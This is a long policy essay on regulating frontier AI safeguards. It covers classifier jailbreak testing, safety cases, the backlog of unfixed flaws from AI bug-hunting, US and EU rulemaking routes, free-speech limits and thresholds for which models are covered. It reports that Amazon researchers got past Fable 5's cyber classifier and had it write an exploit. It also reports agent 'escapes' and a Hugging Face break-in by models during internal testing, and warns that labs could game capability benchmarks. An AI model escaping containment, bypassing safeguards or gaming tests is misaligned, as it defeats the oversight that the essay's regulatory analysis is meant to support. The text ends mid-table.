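The UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief initial test. This matters more than the size of the public contest, because a safeguard works only as well as it holds up against skilled attackers, and a good team may reveal more in a few days than people trying well-known tricks do in a thousand hours. Anthropic's technical report on the models concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", which fits these results.

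Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company built a new classifier and brought the models back on July 1, less than three weeks after the order, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The classifier stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but caused more false alarms during routine coding.

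By the arithmetic above, a technique that works 1% of the time would probably succeed within 100 tries. Anthropic responds that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and that the original technique hadn't exposed any ability unique to Mythos. Both claims could be right, but they are about how much harm a leak does, which a block rate doesn't measure.

During work on earlier models, Anthropic gave government testers at CAISI and AISI several versions of its classifiers, and they found weaknesses both before and after release. In the Fable case, according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Amazon had got past the old ones, so even a safeguard that deserves that description can be bypassed. A regulator therefore needs to know which attacks the testers tried and for how long.

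### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark for a classifier must cover at least how many dangerous requests it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. Either number is easy to improve at the expense of the other. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a classifier that catches every dangerous request but also flags 1% of harmless ones will block about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one.

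Fable 5's safeguards acted in less than 5% of sessions at launch. By November, Anthropic had made them more precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that early testing of Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, some of the blocks that seemed necessary for safety in June were the result of haste, and a regulator could reasonably accept an imprecise safeguard at first and require a better one later.

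Counting misses treats all jailbreaks as equal, which they are not. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale that would score each one on four things, as Quartz (2026) reported:

- how much ability it gives an attacker
- how wide a range of tasks it works on
- how easily someone could turn it into a weapon
- how easy it is to discover

The same group is trying to agree on a definition of "universal jailbreak". Until it does, two companies can both report finding no universal jailbreaks and mean different things by it.

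Anthropic's stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. A regulator could turn this sensible goal into a test. For example, it could require that five expert attackers, given 200 hours, cannot get working attack code for a hospital's systems without setting off an alarm in the first 20 hours. The developer and the regulator should agree on these numbers before they see any results, because a company that has already built a model will be tempted to find its results acceptable.

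### Recording the remaining risk

Some risk will remain after any test, and a safety case is a way to write it down. It starts with a claim, such as "public access to this model will not noticeably increase successful attacks on hospitals". The developer then breaks the claim into smaller ones that evidence can support:

1. The classifiers stop nearly all useful help with such attacks.
2. Monitoring detects people who keep trying.
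3. The developer can close a newly discovered gap within days.
4. Nobody can steal the weights and run the model without the safeguards.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and the argument fails if any one of them is false. Contest results support the first claim but are irrelevant to the fourth. The July episode is relevant to the third. Anthropic needed up to 19 days for repairs, so a safety case that promised them within a week would have needed revision.

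A safety case also requires a developer to state what evidence would change its conclusion. If AISI completed its universal jailbreak, claim 1 would no longer hold, and the safety case should specify in advance whether the developer would then withdraw the model, restrict it, or rely on monitoring while it builds a new classifier. A well-written safety case can hide a weak argument, so reviewers need access to the model and the test records as well as the document.

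### Repair can be the slow step

Project Glasswing was an attempt to shorten the third step of the harmful pathway by removing the flaws. Companies that own their code made quick progress. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Together, the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by May 22.

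Fixes to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have come much more slowly. In November, the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws its models had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers. Only 15 of the fixes dated from the previous two months, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

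The true number of repairs is higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, and leaves out flaws that partners repaired in their own products. The dashboard had shown 421 in early September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The number of known fixes therefore rose by 208 in the period in which VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, counted 15.

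Repairs are falling behind even on the better count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 fixes on May 22. By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 fixes (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, it reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three fixes a day, and the number of reports without a known fix tripled to 4,458. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if no more arrived.

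The backlog contains fewer dangerous flaws than reports, because some reports are wrong or trivial. Outside security firms had checked only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings, and confirmed 94.2% of those they checked. Anthropic sent most of its reports to maintainers without that check, often because the maintainers had asked for all the findings. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, reviewed 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. As of September, Claude had rated 91.5% of findings as high or critical severity, while maintainers rated 51.3% that severe.

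A wrong report, though, can take a volunteer as long to deal with as a right one. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Since late October, curl has accepted reports of minor and medium flaws only in public, where attackers can read them too. The delay also wastes effort because other people find the same flaws in the meantime. The ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November. Even after a flaw is fixed, users aren't protected until they install the fix.

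A government that relies on fixes should therefore measure how many systems run the repaired software, and fund the people who check reports and write fixes. The voluntary clearinghouse that President Trump's executive order called for in June could help by merging duplicates and ranking flaws before they reach a maintainer, but it will make the problem worse if it only passes on more reports.

### Who should do the work and pay for it

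Developers should be responsible for the safeguards in or around their models because they know the system, can change it quickly and profit from it. The July repair would have taken far longer if an agency had first had to learn how Fable 5 worked. But developers have a reason to judge their own safeguards adequate, so someone else should run the decisive tests.

Government laboratories can test mitigations, but they need enough staff to do so for every covered model. CAISI's funding of $10 million a year is a tenth of what Anthropic alone set aside in usage credits for Glasswing. A fee on developers could pay for the tests, as long as the government chooses the testers.

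It is harder to decide who should make repairs outside the model, such as fixing vulnerable software. Secure software protects everyone against every company's models, so no single AI developer has enough reason to pay for it. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. The credits mainly pay for running the models to find flaws, which was already the fast part of the process. The volunteers who have to review the results would benefit more from the donations, although these are much smaller.

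Shared research makes the most sense where every developer faces the same problem and none gains much by solving it alone. The jailbreak scale is one example, and collections of test attacks could be another. Companies will be less eager to share a classifier that lets them sell a model their competitors must hold back. A rule requiring safeguards as good as the best available would pressure those companies to license the classifier, or their competitors to match it.

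### When no mitigation is good enough

Sometimes a danger is clear but no mitigation works well enough against it. Anthropic described this situation in May and responded by withholding the model from the general public. This gave defenders time, but only until someone else built a similar model, which Anthropic expected many companies to do soon. The value of such a delay depends on how much people fix during it, and the figures for open-source software are discouraging.

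Restricted access lets some defenders benefit during the wait but leaves most of them out. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability available to only 200 organisations hardly changes anything for the industry. A small hospital is unlikely to be among the 200, though it may need the help more than a large bank does.

A developer can also release the model but block requests about a dangerous subject, as Anthropic did with most of biology in Fable 5. This works if a classifier can reliably recognise the subject, even if it can't tell good purposes from bad ones. It serves researchers poorly, though some can now apply for Mythos instead. Anthropic kept this division in November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), with Fable available to everyone and Mythos to organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical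 research and pass a check.

An open-weight developer has none of these intermediate options after publication. If the model is dangerous without its safeguards and the outside world isn't ready, the only effective mitigation is to keep the weights private. Even then the model can do harm during internal use, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so the developer still has to restrict what its own staff and agents can do with it.

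## How a mitigation becomes a legal requirement quickly

In June 2026, Anthropic took less than three weeks to build a stronger classifier for Fable 5 and bring the model back. An American regulator that wanted to require an equally good classifier for every similar model would probably have needed years to write the rule, and a court might then have struck it down. Some of this delay is deliberate, because it gives the people who must obey a rule a chance to point out its mistakes.

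### Ordinary rulemaking, stage by stage

Congress usually writes a general duty into a law and leaves an agency to work out the details. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the agency has to publish a proposed rule, let the public comment, and then publish a final rule, a process called *notice-and-comment rulemaking*. Anyone the rule harms can challenge it in court, where judges can strike it down as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

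The best measurements of how long this takes are for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. OSHA took an average of 93 months to develop and issue each standard, with a range of 15 months to 19 years.

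About 54 of the 93 months passed before OSHA published a proposal. During this stage, staff estimate the risk, visit workplaces, and work out whether companies in each industry can carry out and afford the measure. If they need to survey employers, designing the survey and getting it approved takes at least a year. If the rule would heavily burden small businesses, a panel has to hear from their representatives, which adds about eight months. The White House budget office (OMB) then reviews the draft. Such reviews typically take about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*.

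Another 39 months passed, on average, between the proposal and the final rule. OSHA collects written comments and holds hearings where the parties can cross-examine each other's witnesses. It then revises the text and sends it back to the budget office. Opponents have 60 days after publication to sue.

OSHA issues rules more slowly than most agencies, partly because its rules have to meet a stricter test in court. EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported in 2012 that OSHA took 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two to five times as long as some other agencies. By that estimate, the EPA and those other agencies would take about a year and a half to five years.

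The process now takes at least about nine months. Two budget-office reviews take five months, a comment period normally lasts about two, and a rule with large economic effects must usually wait another 60 days before it applies. This total excludes the time needed to study the problem, write the rule and read the comments.

Developers release frontier models much faster than agencies make rules. Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, with Fable 5.1 in between, or about one model every ten weeks. At that pace, it would release nearly four more models during the nine-month minimum and about 40 during an OSHA rulemaking of average length. A rule that named a particular classifier would be out of date before it applied, but one that required a result, such as no successful attacks in a hospital trial, would last longer.

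Deadlines speed up the process. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took 55 months on average, while the other 49 took about 100. The deadlines don't explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual steps.

Extra staff can also speed up a rule. OSHA finished a rule on repetitive-strain injuries within a year of proposing it by assigning nearly 50 full-time staff instead of the usual five, but work on other rules suffered, and Congress then cancelled the new one. A court struck down the quickest of all 58 standards, which set exposure limits for hundreds of chemicals at once, because OSHA had not shown that each chemical posed a significant risk at existing levels. An AI regulator that covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control in a single rule could lose the whole rule because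 the evidence on one of them was weak.

Congress can remove much of this burden by deciding the hardest question, what counts as dangerous, in the law itself. The Clean Air Act lists 187 hazardous pollutants, and the EPA doesn't have to prove that a listed pollutant is harmful before it sets a standard. If a law on frontier AI listed the dangers in the same way, the regulator would only have to show which models create them and which mitigations work.

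### Faster routes and their weaknesses in court

An agency that needs to act quickly can issue an *interim final rule*, which binds companies before the agency invites comments. The agency needs *good cause*, meaning that the normal procedure would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025. Agencies issued 116 of them as interim final rules without a prior proposal and cited good cause for 82. Many dealt with the pandemic. No final rule ever followed 64 of the 116, so an interim rule can stay in force for years without the agency formally answering its critics.

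Judges don't always accept urgency as a reason to skip public comment. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out an interim rule because the EPA had rushed it mainly to help one engine manufacturer out of trouble. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Supreme Court let the government require vaccination of health workers without prior comment, because the government wanted the rule in place before a winter surge of COVID-19. An AI regulator would have a fair case for skipping comment if tests had just shown that a model due out next month could shut down hospitals, but a poor one if it had known about the danger for two years.

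Congress can avoid the argument by waiving the public comment requirement in the law itself, as it did for the pandemic loan programme for small businesses. The agency in charge issued 30 rules this way. This is the safest version of the shortcut, but Congress has to pass the waiver first.

OSHA can also issue an *emergency temporary standard*, which takes effect immediately. It must show that workers face "grave danger" and that the standard is necessary, and it has six months to replace the standard with a permanent one. By 1983, OSHA had issued nine of these standards, and courts had blocked or struck down at least part of five. In the 1983 asbestos case, OSHA estimated that its standard would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but the court found the projection too uncertain, even though there were decades of medical evidence on asbestos. An estimate of how much a new AI model raises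 the chance of an epidemic would be far less certain.

In 2022 the Supreme Court also blocked OSHA's emergency rule on vaccination or testing at large employers, on the same day it decided *Biden v. Missouri*. The majority thought Congress had let OSHA regulate workplace dangers, not public health in general. By contrast, the federal mine safety agency issued five emergency standards between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged them in court. It regulates one industry and inspects every mine at least twice a year. A regulator of five to ten AI developers could know its industry just as well, which should make its emergency claims easier to defend.

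A third route is to put a broad duty in the law and explain it through guidance, which an agency can revise without the full rulemaking procedure. American employers must keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. Although OSHA had no rule on crowds, it used this duty against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But OSHA has to prove that the industry recognised the hazard, and officials told GAO that this may be impossible when a hazard is just emerging. The hazards of new AI capabilities will often be at that stage. Guidance also doesn't bind companies, and since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

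If companies already need a licence, the regulator can add a condition to one company's licence instead of writing a rule for everyone. The Supreme Court allowed agencies to develop policy case by case in *SEC v. Chenery* (1947). Regulators use related tools when they set special conditions for unusual aircraft or issue orders on new chemicals. Because there are so few frontier developers, this would be quick and manageable. The regulator would need a law that made the licence compulsory, and it would have to explain how each condition served that law and justify any differences in how it treated similar companies. One weakness is that a company that wants to launch next week may accept an unlawful condition because suing would take longer.

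Finally, a law can adopt a technical standard written by someone else. When Congress created OSHA, it gave the agency two years to adopt such standards without public comment, and hundreds of OSHA requirements are still based on about 200 of them. The vast majority have not changed since, despite decades of new technology. Federal rules normally adopt one fixed edition, so even a small update needs another rulemaking. If a law automatically adopted every future edition, critics could object that Congress had given its power to a private committee.

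### A fast system for software flaws

The United States already has a system that, within days, sets a binding deadline for fixing a newly discovered danger. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are exploiting. Civilian federal agencies must fix each listed flaw by a deadline.

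CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for listing a flaw:

- It has an identification number in the international catalogue of software flaws.
- There is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, or tried to.
- There is a clear remedy, such as an update from the manufacturer.

An attempted attack on a decoy computer meets the second condition because it shows that real attackers are interested, but a researcher's demonstration that an attack is possible does not meet it.

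On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced its older deadlines with a new directive, eight days after President Trump's executive order had told it to act within 30. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) says that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a repair and an attack. The deadline now depends on four facts: whether the flaw is on the list, whether outsiders can reach the system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether it gives them total control. The full decision table in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* reduces to this:

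| How many of the other three facts apply | Flaw on the list | Flaw not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | Next major upgrade |
| One | 14 days | 60 days, or next major upgrade if the one is total control |
| Two | 3 days | 14 days, or 60 if outsiders can't reach the system |
| All three | 3 days | 3 days |

If a listed flaw has a three-day deadline and gives an attacker total control, the agency must also check whether attackers have already broken in. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every numbered flaw, so an agency only has to work out whether its own system is exposed, which leaves much less to argue about. The rule for setting deadlines stays the same when the facts about a flaw change.

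CISA can move this fast because Congress gave its parent department power over other agencies' computer security. The directive doesn't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. It also doesn't bind private companies, but it may still affect contractors. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), expects agencies to write the new requirements into their contracts.

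The older directive, from 2021, generally gave agencies about three weeks to fix flaws on the list. It made them report their progress but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Even so, a CISA official told Congress in 2023 that agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of listed flaws in two years, and that the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%, according to The Record's *CISA: Agencies seeing steep decrease in known exploited vulnerabilities*.

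Those are the agency's own figures, but an outside study is consistent with them. The security company Bitsight found that in 2023 federal agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadline, according to a news report republished by Proteus Cyber. About 40% of the others met it, which would put the agencies at roughly 65%. Agencies differ from private companies in other ways, so the directive may not explain the whole gap.

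The new deadlines, which apply from December 7, 2026, are very ambitious. Organisations of all kinds fully repaired only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median repair took 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA responds that few flaws need the fastest treatment. At one large agency it examined, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

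An AI regulator could copy the basic design. A law would set the duties once, and the regulator would keep a list of dangerous capabilities with a minimum safeguard for each. A model that showed a listed capability would need the matching safeguard before release. The government could immediately apply such a list to the AI it buys.

Two of CISA's conditions for listing a flaw would cause problems in a rule for AI, though. CISA lists a flaw only after attackers have tried to use it, but a rule on biological weapons has to work before the first attack. CISA also lists only flaws that have a remedy. Nobody has a remedy for some AI capabilities, so the regulator would need to be able to prohibit release when it can't require a fix.

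### The European Union's route

The EU has chosen the broad duty explained by guidance. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models on the market. Article 55 requires these developers to:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use
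- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but they don't specify which tests to run or how good a safeguard has to be. A *Code of Practice* published in July 2025 gives more detail. Independent experts drafted it in under a year, with comments from developers, researchers and civil society. Companies that sign it promise to write a safety framework, examine four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation), decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and send the AI Office a report on each model.

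Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the Act either way. A company that follows the code can use it to show that it complies. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

Changing the code is much easier than changing the Act. The AI Office can bring experts and companies together to revise it, and the Commission and the member states then judge whether the new version is adequate. Parliament does not have to vote. But companies can decline to sign a stricter version, which gives them influence over how strict it becomes. The Commission can respond by formally approving a code to give it general validity throughout the EU. Official European standards should eventually take over much of the code's role, though these usually take years to write.

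The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require mitigations. It can also restrict a model's availability, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

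The first major test of these powers concerns the break-ins of summer 2026. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported that the replies arrived on November 24.

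It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some of the models involved had not been released. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Act would not require a developer to contain an unreleased model until the model had already got out and affected the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested a better argument, that the companies failed to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development, but a court may have to decide how far that extends before release.

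The case is also slow. The Commission asked its questions in October and had not formally opened proceedings more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Both companies had signed the code.

In practice, the arrangement combines self-certification with notification, backed by unusually strong powers to withdraw a model that is already on sale. It isn't approval regulation, because a developer that has sent in its report doesn't have to wait for an answer. The withdrawal powers are much less useful for an open-weight model.

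### Whether a president can do it alone

Rulemaking and licensing both depend on a law that gives an agency the power to act. An executive order, which some people would like the president to use instead, can direct federal agencies but cannot create a new duty for private companies without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

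The executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme and did not try to make mitigations a legal requirement. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, points out that the order leaves open what happens to a company that stays out. Agencies could therefore reward companies that take part, for example when awarding contracts.

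Congress has already passed laws that a president can use to impose requirements on AI developers. President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supplies, to make developers report test results. President Trump later revoked the order. Export controls are more powerful. They forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and Congress has exempted export controls from notice-and-comment rulemaking and most court review.

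So the executive can sometimes use export law to stop a particular model very quickly. But export law governs what foreign countries and their citizens may receive, so it is a poor basis for a general system of tests and safeguards at home. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear permission from Congress before an agency uses an old law for a major new programme. *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball, 2026) discusses why the executive branch lacks clear authority to require vetting before release. That objection is right about a permanent regime, which needs a statute.

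A statute would also limit what officials can do. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that even the voluntary scheme should not become a way to punish companies for political reasons. An export order that courts can barely review is easier to misuse in this way than a law with published tests, written explanations and a right of appeal.

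### Whether review is an unlawful restraint on speech

Even Congress can't override the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to a *prior restraint*, an official ban on speech before it happens. If a model's weights or answers count as speech, a law that forbids releasing the model without permission looks like a prior restraint.

The best precedent for this view is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a panel of appeals judges held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption source code. The full court withdrew that opinion so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

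Other decisions favour regulation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a different appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. The case for protecting model weights is weaker than for source code, because programmers read code to learn from it and hardly anyone can read billions of weights. In 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. That ruling is provisional, and the Supreme Court has not settled the question.

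How easily the law could be defended would depend heavily on what it requires. Forbidding a model to carry out break-ins regulates conduct. Requiring it to refuse questions about viruses is closer to censorship, and also affects users who want to read the answers. A test for political bias would be the hardest to defend.

If judges treated release as speech, the Supreme Court's decision in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) would probably shape the approval procedure. Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. The Court held that such a board must decide quickly, must go to court itself if it wants to ban a film, and must carry the burden of proof. Approval regulation puts that burden on the developer. Courts would be much less likely to strike down a law that required developers to notify the regulator and gave the regulator 30 days to ask a judge to stop the release. Congress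 could write that procedure into the law in case a court rejected the approval requirement.

### Duties that arrive before the tests

A legislature can also move too fast. Khan makes this objection to OpenAI's blueprint, which would replace state laws on frontier AI with a federal system. Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, but there are no agreed methods yet for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. If Congress cancelled the state laws before those methods existed, California would lose its law before the federal replacement could work.

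Such a gap can last for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Khan writes that four years later the government still had not settled which incidents count.

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) raises the broader worry that lawmakers may demand something engineers can't yet do, such as reliably marking text as AI-generated, or regulate a danger that turns out to be small. The paper cites the alarm about amateur biologists in 2010, when a company announced the first life form made with a computer and the predicted disasters didn't happen. It also shows that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers on making a pandemic as chatbots had given students in a widely reported exercise. That was a fair criticism of the evidence in 2024, but it is much less persuasive for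 cyberattacks now that models have found thousands of serious flaws and broken into real companies.

Congress could easily avoid the danger of losing state laws by leaving them in force until the federal regulator has published its tests and used them on a few models. Developers would face several sets of rules in the meantime, but the state laws mostly require them to publish and follow their own safety plans, which they already do.

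The problem of missing tests is harder, because waiting for them also has a drawback. If Congress passes no law until every test is ready, rulemaking can't start until then. The EU passed its law first. Its duties took effect in August 2025, about three weeks after the code explaining them appeared, and the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Companies had time to prepare, and the prospect of enforcement gave everyone a reason to finish the details.

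American lawmakers could do something similar, one danger at a time. They could require cyber safeguards first, because government testers already measure models' hacking skills. Safeguards against biological weapons could follow once the regulator has a test that is faster than an eight-week laboratory trial but more informative than a written exam. For loss of control, where the methods are weakest, the law could start with access for inspectors and a duty to keep and search records of what models do, since neither requires an agreed test.

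## Which models and which uses are covered

A law that requires cyber safeguards has to define which models need them. If the definition is too broad, the regulator spends its time on harmless models, and if it is too narrow, a dangerous model reaches the public untested. Any definition will result in some errors of both kinds because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, most risks vary continuously while a threshold is a sharp boundary. Lawmakers and officials have based that boundary on training computation, company size and measured capability, and have also let an agency single out particular models.

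### Training computation

Most current laws cover models based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The California, New York and Illinois laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

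A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so the regulator has time to prepare, and nobody has to test a model to find out whether the law applies. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the threshold would probably affect only a few companies, once or twice a year each.

But a fixed threshold covers more models every year. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the computation used to train frontier models doubles about every six months, or grows tenfold in about 20 months. A model that only the richest companies could train when a law passed may be ordinary two years later. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the EU's threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

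The threshold also misses dangerous models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, to reach frontier capabilities while staying below it: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and letting the finished model compute for longer on each question. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers (*distillation*). Regulators mostly have to trust the numbers developers report, because no government has an independent technical way to check them.

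The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would close part of this gap by counting later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ total. But the regulator could only raise the threshold, not lower it. It could therefore exempt harmless models but not cover dangerous ones trained with less computation, and Anthropic expects that the computation needed to train a dangerous model may fall. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is even less flexible because, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a new definition would need a joint resolution of Congress.

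Any such threshold gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A company at the frontier would lose too much performance by staying below it, but a company planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations could easily cut it to 0.9 × 10²⁶ and let the model compute for longer when it is used.

### Company size

Revenue and spending thresholds keep the number of reviews small and spare start-ups the cost. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $50 million in revenue *and* at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Anthropic's framework would cover developers whose models exceed 10²⁵ operations and who either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue *or* spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

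Because Anthropic's rule uses "or" where the bill uses "and", a laboratory that spends $2 billion a year and sells nothing would fall under Anthropic's rule but escape the bill's heavier duties. A company could therefore reduce its obligations under the bill by keeping its models for internal use. The amounts are also fairly arbitrary. PPC Land reported that Anthropic's earlier transparency proposal set the revenue threshold at about $100 million.

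Size is a poor measure of danger in both directions. A giant company's mediocre model counts, while a start-up's excellent hacking model doesn't.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold comes closest to what the regulator cares about, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law's testing requirement applies to it.

The tests can also stop working. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", and said it was less confident in its risk assessment than before because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Developers may also aim for a score just below the threshold. AI start-up founder Siméon Campos warned that laboratories could game the benchmarks (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026). The federal government's cyber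 threshold is classified, which makes it harder to game but leaves developers unsure whether it applies to them.

Capability tests can raise false alarms too, as the gap between written and laboratory results showed in the biology trial by Hong and colleagues. A rule based on a badly chosen ability can also cover far more models than its supporters intended. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill to ban superintelligence whose criteria include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September, models that nobody calls superintelligent had already done that.

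### Designation by an agency

An agency can also decide model by model. The European Commission may designate a model below its computation threshold if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for these designations.

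The United States has singled out individual models without using such a procedure. The Commerce Department's export order of June 12, 2026 targeted two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Miami Herald. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and the developer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, told Axios that it is hard to build "when there's a moving target".

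Designation by an agency is the quickest way to cover a model that no formula covers, but the agency has to know about the model first. Developers have a reason to keep quiet about what their models can do, since announcing a remarkable hacking ability could lead the agency to designate the model. The agency may also designate a harmless model or single out a company it dislikes.

### One model under all four

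Suppose a company with 60 employees earns $10 million a year, spends $100 million on development and trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The model is mediocre at most things, but in the hospital trial it helps as many volunteers as last year's best model did.

| Rule | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|
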